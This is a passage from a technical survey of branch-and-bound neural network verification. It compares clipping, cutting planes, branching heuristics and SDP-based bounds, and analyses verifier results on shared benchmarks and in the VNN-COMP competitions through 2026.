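None of this shows how joint constraints would perform with input splits. The published experiments with MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add joint constraints to searches that split neurons, as do Zhou and colleagues' experiments combining clipping with cuts. The closest test, in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness*, used a semidefinite relaxation, random weights and a single input split. Combining joint constraints with input splits should be possible, since root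 cuts also stay valid after input splits, but it may help little because many neurons are already stable in a small box.

### Clipping with neuron splits

On image networks, clipping every unstable neuron in every subproblem takes too long. The verifier therefore applies complete clipping only to the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, using a score based on the triangle term of BaBSR.

Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off on a CIFAR-10 network with 200 images. Without clipping, the search verified 84 images with an average of 6,109 subproblems in 4.2 seconds. When it clipped 20 neurons per layer, it verified 86 images with an average of 4,462 subproblems in about the same time. Clipping all neurons reduced the average to 1,882 subproblems, but the time rose to 8.2 seconds and one of the 86 images timed out.

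The next table compares clipping with and without BICCOS cuts. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, the average time in seconds and the average number of subproblems. The oval21 column uses the 2022 sample of 30 properties.

| Version | oval21 | cifar10-resnet | cifar100 | tinyimagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-CROWN | 20 / 29.4 / 30,950 | 60 / 9.2 / 2,106 | 119 / 8.2 / 1,536 | 135 / 8.7 / 831 |
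| beta-CROWN + clipping | 22 / 28.2 / 20,191 | 62 / 6.1 / 478 | 126 / 6.6 / 153 | 140 / 9.5 / 188 |
| BICCOS | 25 / 31.7 / 12,730 | 63 / 16.7 / 5,429 | 121 / 8.8 / 770 | 138 / 9.7 / 498 |
| BICCOS + clipping | 27 / 46.5 / 14,033 | 64 / 11.8 / 2,643 | 131 / 8.2 / 122 | 144 / 10.5 / 118 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 63 instead of 62 for beta-CROWN with clipping on cifar10-resnet.)

Combining clipping with cuts gains roughly the sum of what each gains alone. On oval21, clipping alone proved two more properties than beta-CROWN, cuts alone five more, and both together seven more. On cifar100, the methods gained seven and two separately and 12 together. This makes sense because cuts tighten the final bound while clipping tightens the intermediate bounds.

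Clipping proved more properties than cuts did on the two largest benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet. The comparison may be slightly unfair to BICCOS, whose own paper reports 125 and 140 proofs instead of 121 and 138. Clipping and cuts are about equal if the higher figures are used.

On seven smaller networks with 200 images each, cuts helped more than clipping. Beta-CROWN verified 716 of the 1,400 images, and adding clipping raised this to 731. BICCOS, which uses cuts, verified 775 without clipping and 779 with it.

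Running time again fell much less than the number of subproblems. On cifar100, clipping reduced the average number of subproblems by 90% and the average time by 19%. Clipping also works beyond ReLU networks. On a small vision transformer, it raised verified accuracy from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### Looking two splits ahead

Clipping gets more out of each split, whereas a better branching rule chooses a more useful split in the first place. FSB tests each shortlisted split by bounding both halves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends the test by one level. The verifier takes the 15 neurons with the highest BaBSR scores, simulates a split on each, and then simulates another split in both halves. The score of a candidate is

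$$S_0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{S^+ S^-}{S^+ + S^- + 1},$$

where $S_0$ measures the immediate tightening of the bounds, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of the next splits in the two halves. The fraction favours balanced splits. With values of 9 and 1 it is about 0.8, and with 5 and 5 it is about 2.3.

Each candidate needs two bounds at the first level and four at the second, so one decision can take 90 bound computations. The verifier therefore uses lookahead only in the first five rounds and then returns to FSB. A bad split near the root wastes the most work, because the search repeats that work in both halves.

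On six image networks, lookahead reduced the average time for properties that needed splitting by 8% to 22%. On several networks, using lookahead only in the first round gave most of this reduction. The number of proofs rose only from 411 to 413. The paper doesn't give subproblem counts, so it is unknown how much smaller lookahead made the tree.

The gains in Marabou were less even. With BaBSR as the underlying rule, lookahead increased the number of solved properties from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355. Seventeen of the 36 extra properties came from one benchmark, where the total rose from 30 to 47. The paper's headline gain of 57% comes from this benchmark and depends on the depth setting. With a depth of 4 or 6 instead of 5, only 36 of the benchmark's properties were solved. Lookahead also slows down easy properties. One took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead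 of 538.

The simulated splits can also show that the verifier never has to split certain other neurons, because a neuron that is active in both halves of a split must be active everywhere. The paper uses this rule in Marabou but calls it unsound for α,β-CROWN, because the bounds there can become looser after a split. That reason is unconvincing, since a loose bound is still valid. Davis and Wu later proved the rule sound whenever the underlying bounds are sound.

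No experiment compares lookahead branching with and without cuts. Davis and Wu shorten BICCOS cuts by simulating splits, which can improve the cuts, but they still use the existing branching rule to choose which neuron to split.

### Splitting where the relaxation failed

BaBSR's triangle term measures a triangle at its highest point, $z = 0$, even if inputs near that point play no part in the relaxation's failure. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) measures the error at $x^*$, the input where the proof failed. This is the corner of the box that minimises the final linear expression. MN-BaB checks the same corner for a counterexample.

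If $x^*$ is not a real counterexample, the verifier computes each neuron's input $z^*$ at that point. The score of an unstable neuron with weight $A$ in the backward expression is

$$|A| \left( \frac{u\,(z^* - l)}{u - l} - \mathrm{ReLU}(z^*) \right) \quad \text{if } A < 0,$$

and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the height of the triangle's upper side above the true output at $z^*$. Neurons with positive weights score 0 because the verifier uses their lower line, whose slope it can already adjust by gradient ascent.

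Suppose one neuron has limits −4 and 16, another has limits −4 and 4, and both have weight −1 and zero bias. BaBSR scores them 3.2 and 2, so it splits the wider one. But if $z^*$ is 12 for the wide neuron and 0 for the narrow one, their errors at the failed point are 0.8 and 2, so the new rule splits the narrow one.

The score needs no trial splits. The verifier already has the weights, and evaluating the network at $x^*$ also checks for a counterexample. Li and colleagues compared the rule with BaBSR and FSB in α,β-CROWN. Each cell gives the mean number of branches, the mean and median times in seconds, and the percentage of timeouts.

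| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 40.7 / 3.9 / 5 | 48,757 / 29.4 / 3.6 / 4 | 34,936 / 26.1 / 4.4 / 3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 25.2 / 4.4 / 3 | 52,884 / 30.9 / 3.0 / 4 | 19,768 / 19.6 / 3.4 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 9.8 / 8.1 / 0 | 8 / 7.1 / 7.0 / 0 | 6 / 10.3 / 10.3 / 0 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 8.5 / 0.6 / 1 | 996 / 9.6 / 0.6 / 1 | 651 / 8.4 / 0.7 / 1 |

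FSB had the smallest mean tree on all four networks and the shortest mean time on three. The counterexample-guided rule had the shortest median time on the three CIFAR-10 networks. It is therefore faster on typical properties, where FSB's trial splits take more time than they save, but FSB does better on the few hard properties that dominate the mean. The counterexample-guided rule did better than BaBSR on Base and Deep and worse on Wide and ConvBig.

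When Li and colleagues included the errors from the lower lines in the score, the mean number of branches on Base rose from 578 to 43,855 on the properties that both versions solved. They did not test the rule with cuts. Like BaBSR, the score may count error that cuts have already removed.

### A tighter region for hidden layers

One recent method again uses constraints between neurons but avoids most of the computation they add during the search. SDP-CROWN, which verifies ball-shaped input regions, had worked best on networks trained to respond weakly to small input changes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends SDP-CROWN to ordinary networks and combines it with branch-and-bound.

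A weight matrix turns a ball of inputs into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which can be much wider in some directions. The new method keeps the exact tilted ellipsoid at the first layer, where its shape describes how the neurons' inputs vary together. Using this shape requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. To avoid a semidefinite solver, the verifier checks a stricter condition that only requires summing the absolute values in each row.

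This sum takes the most computation of any part of the bound. During the search, the verifier keeps the sum's multipliers fixed at their values from the original problem, so it computes the sum only once. For each subproblem, it adjusts only the remaining parameters and beta-CROWN's split multipliers, starting from the parent's values.

On five networks trained without limits on their response to small changes, the bound alone verified 37.5% to 90.5% of images. Splitting added 4.5 to 17.5 percentage points and took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long. BICCOS verified 3.5% to 30.5% on the same networks, at most one percentage point more than beta-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension to other input shapes but test only balls, so these gains may not carry over to the box-shaped regions in the other benchmarks.

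## The verifiers on shared benchmarks

The SDP-FO models are seven small image classifiers, named after the semidefinite solver introduced in the same paper. The test uses 200 images per network and allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on the handwritten-digit network and up to 2/255 on the six CIFAR-10 networks. Zhou and colleagues ran BICCOS on them and reran beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and Venus2, the later version of the verifier with dependency cuts. They took MN-BaB's figures from the GCP-CROWN paper and ERAN's from the beta-CROWN paper.

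Each cell gives the verified accuracy in percent and the average time in seconds. The time limit per image was 600 seconds for MN-BaB and 200 seconds for the four tools to its right. ERAN's limit is undocumented. A dash means the tool did not support the network or failed with errors.

| Network | Upper limit | ERAN | MN-BaB | Venus2 | beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
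| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 44.5 / 135.9 | – | 35.5 / 148.4 | 71.0 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 7.3 | 75.5 / 13.4 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 41.5 / 4.8 | 42.5 / 68.3 | 47.5 / 26.0 | 45.5 / 5.2 | 48.5 / 4.8 | 49.0 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 45.0 / 4.9 | 46.0 / 37.7 | 47.5 / 13.1 | 46.5 / 0.8 | 48.0 / 1.5 | 48.5 / 1.8 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 37.5 / 34.3 | 35.0 / 140.3 | 33.5 / 72.4 | 42.5 / 4.8 | 47.5 / 9.7 | 48.5 / 10.3 |
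| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 48.5 / 7.0 | 49.0 / 70.9 | 49.0 / 37.3 | 51.0 / 0.8 | 54.5 / 3.8 | 56.0 / 5.2 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 38.0 / 343.6 | – | – | 47.5 / 6.4 | 49.0 / 10.1 | 54.5 / 17.8 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 53.5 / 43.8 | – | – | 56.0 / 3.2 | 58.5 / 8.3 | 62.0 / 9.6 |

The last three columns are the best evidence on cuts, because these methods share their search code, branching rule and hardware. Beta-CROWN verified 720 of the 1,400 images, GCP-CROWN 753 and BICCOS 788. At most 830 could be robust, which leaves 110 images undecided for beta-CROWN, 77 for GCP-CROWN with the solver's cuts, and 42 for BICCOS, whose default version can use both kinds of cut. The later rerun for *Clip-and-Verify* verified 4 fewer images with beta-CROWN and 13 fewer with BICCOS, so a gap of a few images is weak evidence that one tool is better than another.

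The solver's cuts did not help on the handwritten-digit network, where GCP-CROWN verified one image fewer than beta-CROWN. BICCOS without the solver's cuts verified all 153 images that had survived the attack, two more than the default version. It also needed fewer cuts, averaging 91 to 169 per hard image across the seven networks, compared with 268 to 603 for GCP-CROWN.

### Reading the times

On CIFAR CNN-A-Mix, beta-CROWN is slower than the two methods with cuts when timeouts are included. If each undecided image counts as 200 seconds, the average over the 106 images on which the attack failed is about 43 seconds for beta-CROWN, 29 for GCP-CROWN and 26 for BICCOS. Beta-CROWN's reported average is only 4.8 seconds, half that of the other two, but it must leave out the timeouts. Beta-CROWN left 21 possibly robust images undecided, and at 200 seconds each, these would add 21 seconds to an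 average over all 200 images.

MN-BaB's average of 140 seconds may well include its timeouts. It left 36 images undecided, which at 600 seconds each would add 108 seconds to an average over all 200 images. The figures for its other three networks also fit this explanation. The table therefore does not show that MN-BaB was 29 times slower than beta-CROWN, although MN-BaB did verify fewer images with three times the time limit.

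The subproblem counts are also hard to compare, because each average covers only the images that the method proved by splitting. GCP-CROWN averaged more subproblems than beta-CROWN on five of the seven networks, probably because it finished harder images. BICCOS averaged fewer on six. The largest drop was on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, from 63,810 with beta-CROWN to 28,559 with GCP-CROWN and 9,903 with BICCOS.

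### MN-BaB's two records against beta-CROWN

In its own paper, MN-BaB verified more images than beta-CROWN on two of three residual networks and the same number on the third. On the four SDP-FO networks MN-BaB could run, it verified 345 of 800 images, compared with 371 for beta-CROWN. ERAN, which uses the same PRIMA constraints with a general solver, also verified 345.

The networks explain part of the difference. The SDP-FO models are small, and most were trained on adversarial examples. MN-BaB was also slightly behind beta-CROWN on the small convolutional networks in its own paper, and its joint constraints helped more on the residual network with weaker regularisation. Hardware and software may explain some of the rest. MN-BaB's figures date from 2022, while Zhou and colleagues reran beta-CROWN with newer code on an H100 GPU with 96 GB of memory. MN-BaB had the longer time limit, so the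 time limits cannot explain why it did worse.

MN-BaB's developers tested beta-CROWN on the residual networks, and GCP-CROWN's developers published MN-BaB's results on the SDP-FO benchmarks. Developers may configure a rival's verifier less well than their own. This matters for MN-BaB because its team picked its mode by hand for each benchmark in the 2022 competition.

That competition, VNN-COMP, makes a fairer comparison because each team sets up its own tool. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and teams fix their settings before they see the final test problems. Two of the 2022 benchmarks, sri-resnet-a and sri-resnet-b, used residual networks. According to Müller and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 20 properties on the first and 28 on the second, and MN-BaB proved 18 and 27. α,β-CROWN apparently ran without cuts here, because it needed CPLEX, the solver that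 supplies GCP-CROWN's cuts, only for the oval21 benchmark. MN-BaB therefore no longer led on residual networks in the number of proofs, but it was still the fastest tool on 19 and 24 of the properties, compared with 7 and 9 for α,β-CROWN.

### Where α,β-CROWN's lead came from in 2022

α,β-CROWN won the 2022 competition with 1,274.9 points, ahead of MN-BaB with 1,017.5 and VeriNet with 892.4. The three found almost equal numbers of counterexamples (227, 227 and 228), so the difference lay in the proofs. The table gives the number of properties proved. The row "Four others" combines the benchmarks on which the tools differed by at most one proof.

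| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | 152 | 106 | 57 |
| cifar-biasfield | 69 | 36 | 69 |
| carvana-unet | 39 | 19 | 3 |
| mnist-fc | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| cifar100-tinyimagenet | 69 | 60 | 48 |
| vggnet16 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| oval21 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| sri-resnet-a | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| sri-resnet-b | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Four others | 241 | 242 | 242 |
| Total | 723 | 585 | 526 |

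α,β-CROWN proved 138 more properties than MN-BaB, and 99 of these came from the first three benchmarks. Only six came from oval21, the one benchmark on which it appears to have used the solver's cuts. The solver's cuts added five proofs in the later rerun of oval21 by Zhou and colleagues, so they probably account for only a small part of the 138. The rest must come from other parts of the tool, such as its handling of large or unusual networks.

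Marabou also proved 19 properties on oval21. It ran on a CPU and was the fastest tool on 17 of them, but it gave one wrong answer on the benchmark. MN-BaB needs a CPU to compute its joint constraints and a GPU to compute its bounds. Its team chose a machine with a strong GPU but only eight virtual processors over another with 32 and a different GPU.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN also won in 2024, as Zhou and colleagues note. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, observe that the best tools in both years combined bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound.

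MN-BaB, ERAN, OVAL (which includes Active Set), Marabou, VeriNet and Venus were not among the thirteen tools in 2026. Elena Botoeva, one of Venus's developers, entered a new tool called Bright. Its description lists bound propagation, branch-and-bound and the option of handing some subproblems to a mixed-integer solver, but does not mention dependency cuts.

α,β-CROWN is the only entrant whose team lists cutting planes among its methods, naming both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The team's description does not specify the benchmarks on which it switches them on. It no longer lists CPLEX among the required licences, only Gurobi, which cannot export its cuts. The solver's cuts were therefore probably off everywhere, which would leave BICCOS as the only source. The oval21 benchmark, where solver cuts had helped most clearly in 2022, was not part of the 2026 competition.

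Some other entrants use related ideas. NeuralSAT learns clauses from finished subproblems, and several tools can call a general solver that adds its own cuts. PyRAT, in third place, represents the possible neuron values by zonotopes, shapes that track how neurons depend on common inputs, and splits on inputs or neurons.

The description of Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, includes no joint constraints. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, a mixed-integer solver and a GPU search. The table shows how many properties each of the four leading tools proved on six of the 24 regular benchmarks and on all 24 together.

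| Benchmark (properties) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 (200) | 127 | 125 | 88 | 104 |
| tinyimagenet (200) | 139 | 139 | 75 | 100 |
| certified training (60) | 27 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| relusplitter (120) | 96 | 96 | 70 | 84 |
| vit (200) | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| nn4sys (194) | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| All 24 (3,373) | 1,982 | 1,947 | 1,586 | 1,639 |

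In the BICCOS paper, the method's cuts added a few proofs on both cifar100 and tinyimagenet. In 2026, Vibecheck came within two proofs of α,β-CROWN on cifar100 and matched it on tinyimagenet. A good implementation with no listed cuts can therefore match or nearly match one with cuts on these networks. The cuts may still be useful, since Vibecheck might prove more with them.

α,β-CROWN's clearest lead over Vibecheck on image classifiers was on the certified-training benchmark, with 27 proofs to 22. The benchmark's designers had first run α,β-CROWN on candidate properties for up to 1,000 seconds each. For each of six networks they then took two properties that it solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that it failed to solve. One tool's running times thus determined the mix of easy and hard problems, so the benchmark is not neutral between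 tools.

### What the scores leave out

Many competition problems need neither splits nor cuts. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties on a machine with no GPU, more than a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. It proved 120 properties on the malware-classification benchmark, one fewer than the best tools, but none on cifar100 or tinyimagenet.

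The 2026 rules gave no bonus for speed, so a tool scored the same whether it proved a property in one second or just before the time limit. Joint constraints that only make a search faster would therefore not raise a tool's score. The time limits were also fairly short, averaging about 100 seconds per property for cifar100 and tinyimagenet, which puts methods that first have to find cuts at a disadvantage.

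A high score does not always indicate tight bounds either, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vit benchmark, which uses small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so some of these proofs may be wrong too. Its result still accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of a perfect 2,400. α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark designed to expose errors in verifiers.

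### Different tools for different problems

An overall ranking also doesn't show which problems each tool can solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) is an independent comparison of verifiers that prove robustness to small input changes. In slides on the work, König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier is best and that the tools complement one another across networks, datasets and perturbation sizes. This held for both CPU and GPU tools, and the GPU tools included MN-BaB and a verifier from the CROWN family. König and colleagues see major potential in running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one for each problem.

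For example, on the SDP-FO models, Venus2 verified four more images than beta-CROWN on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv but 18 fewer on CNN-A-Mix. In the 2026 competition, ACT proved one of the aircraft collision-avoidance properties in 1.0 seconds, faster than any other tool, but took 99 seconds on another that PyRAT proved in 2.1 seconds.

Tools' results can also differ for reasons unrelated to their relaxations. On the 2022 benchmark cifar100-tinyimagenet, MN-BaB found three counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found none, so MN-BaB solved at least three problems that α,β-CROWN did not. MN-BaB probably had a better attack, since tighter bounds do not find counterexamples.

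For the same reason, comparing MN-BaB with α,β-CROWN cannot measure the value of joint constraints. The two verifiers also differ in their branching rules, batch sizes, intermediate bounds and supported network types. Switching the constraints on and off within one verifier avoids most of these differences, but the result still depends on how good that verifier is, as MN-BaB's tests on ResNet6-A showed.
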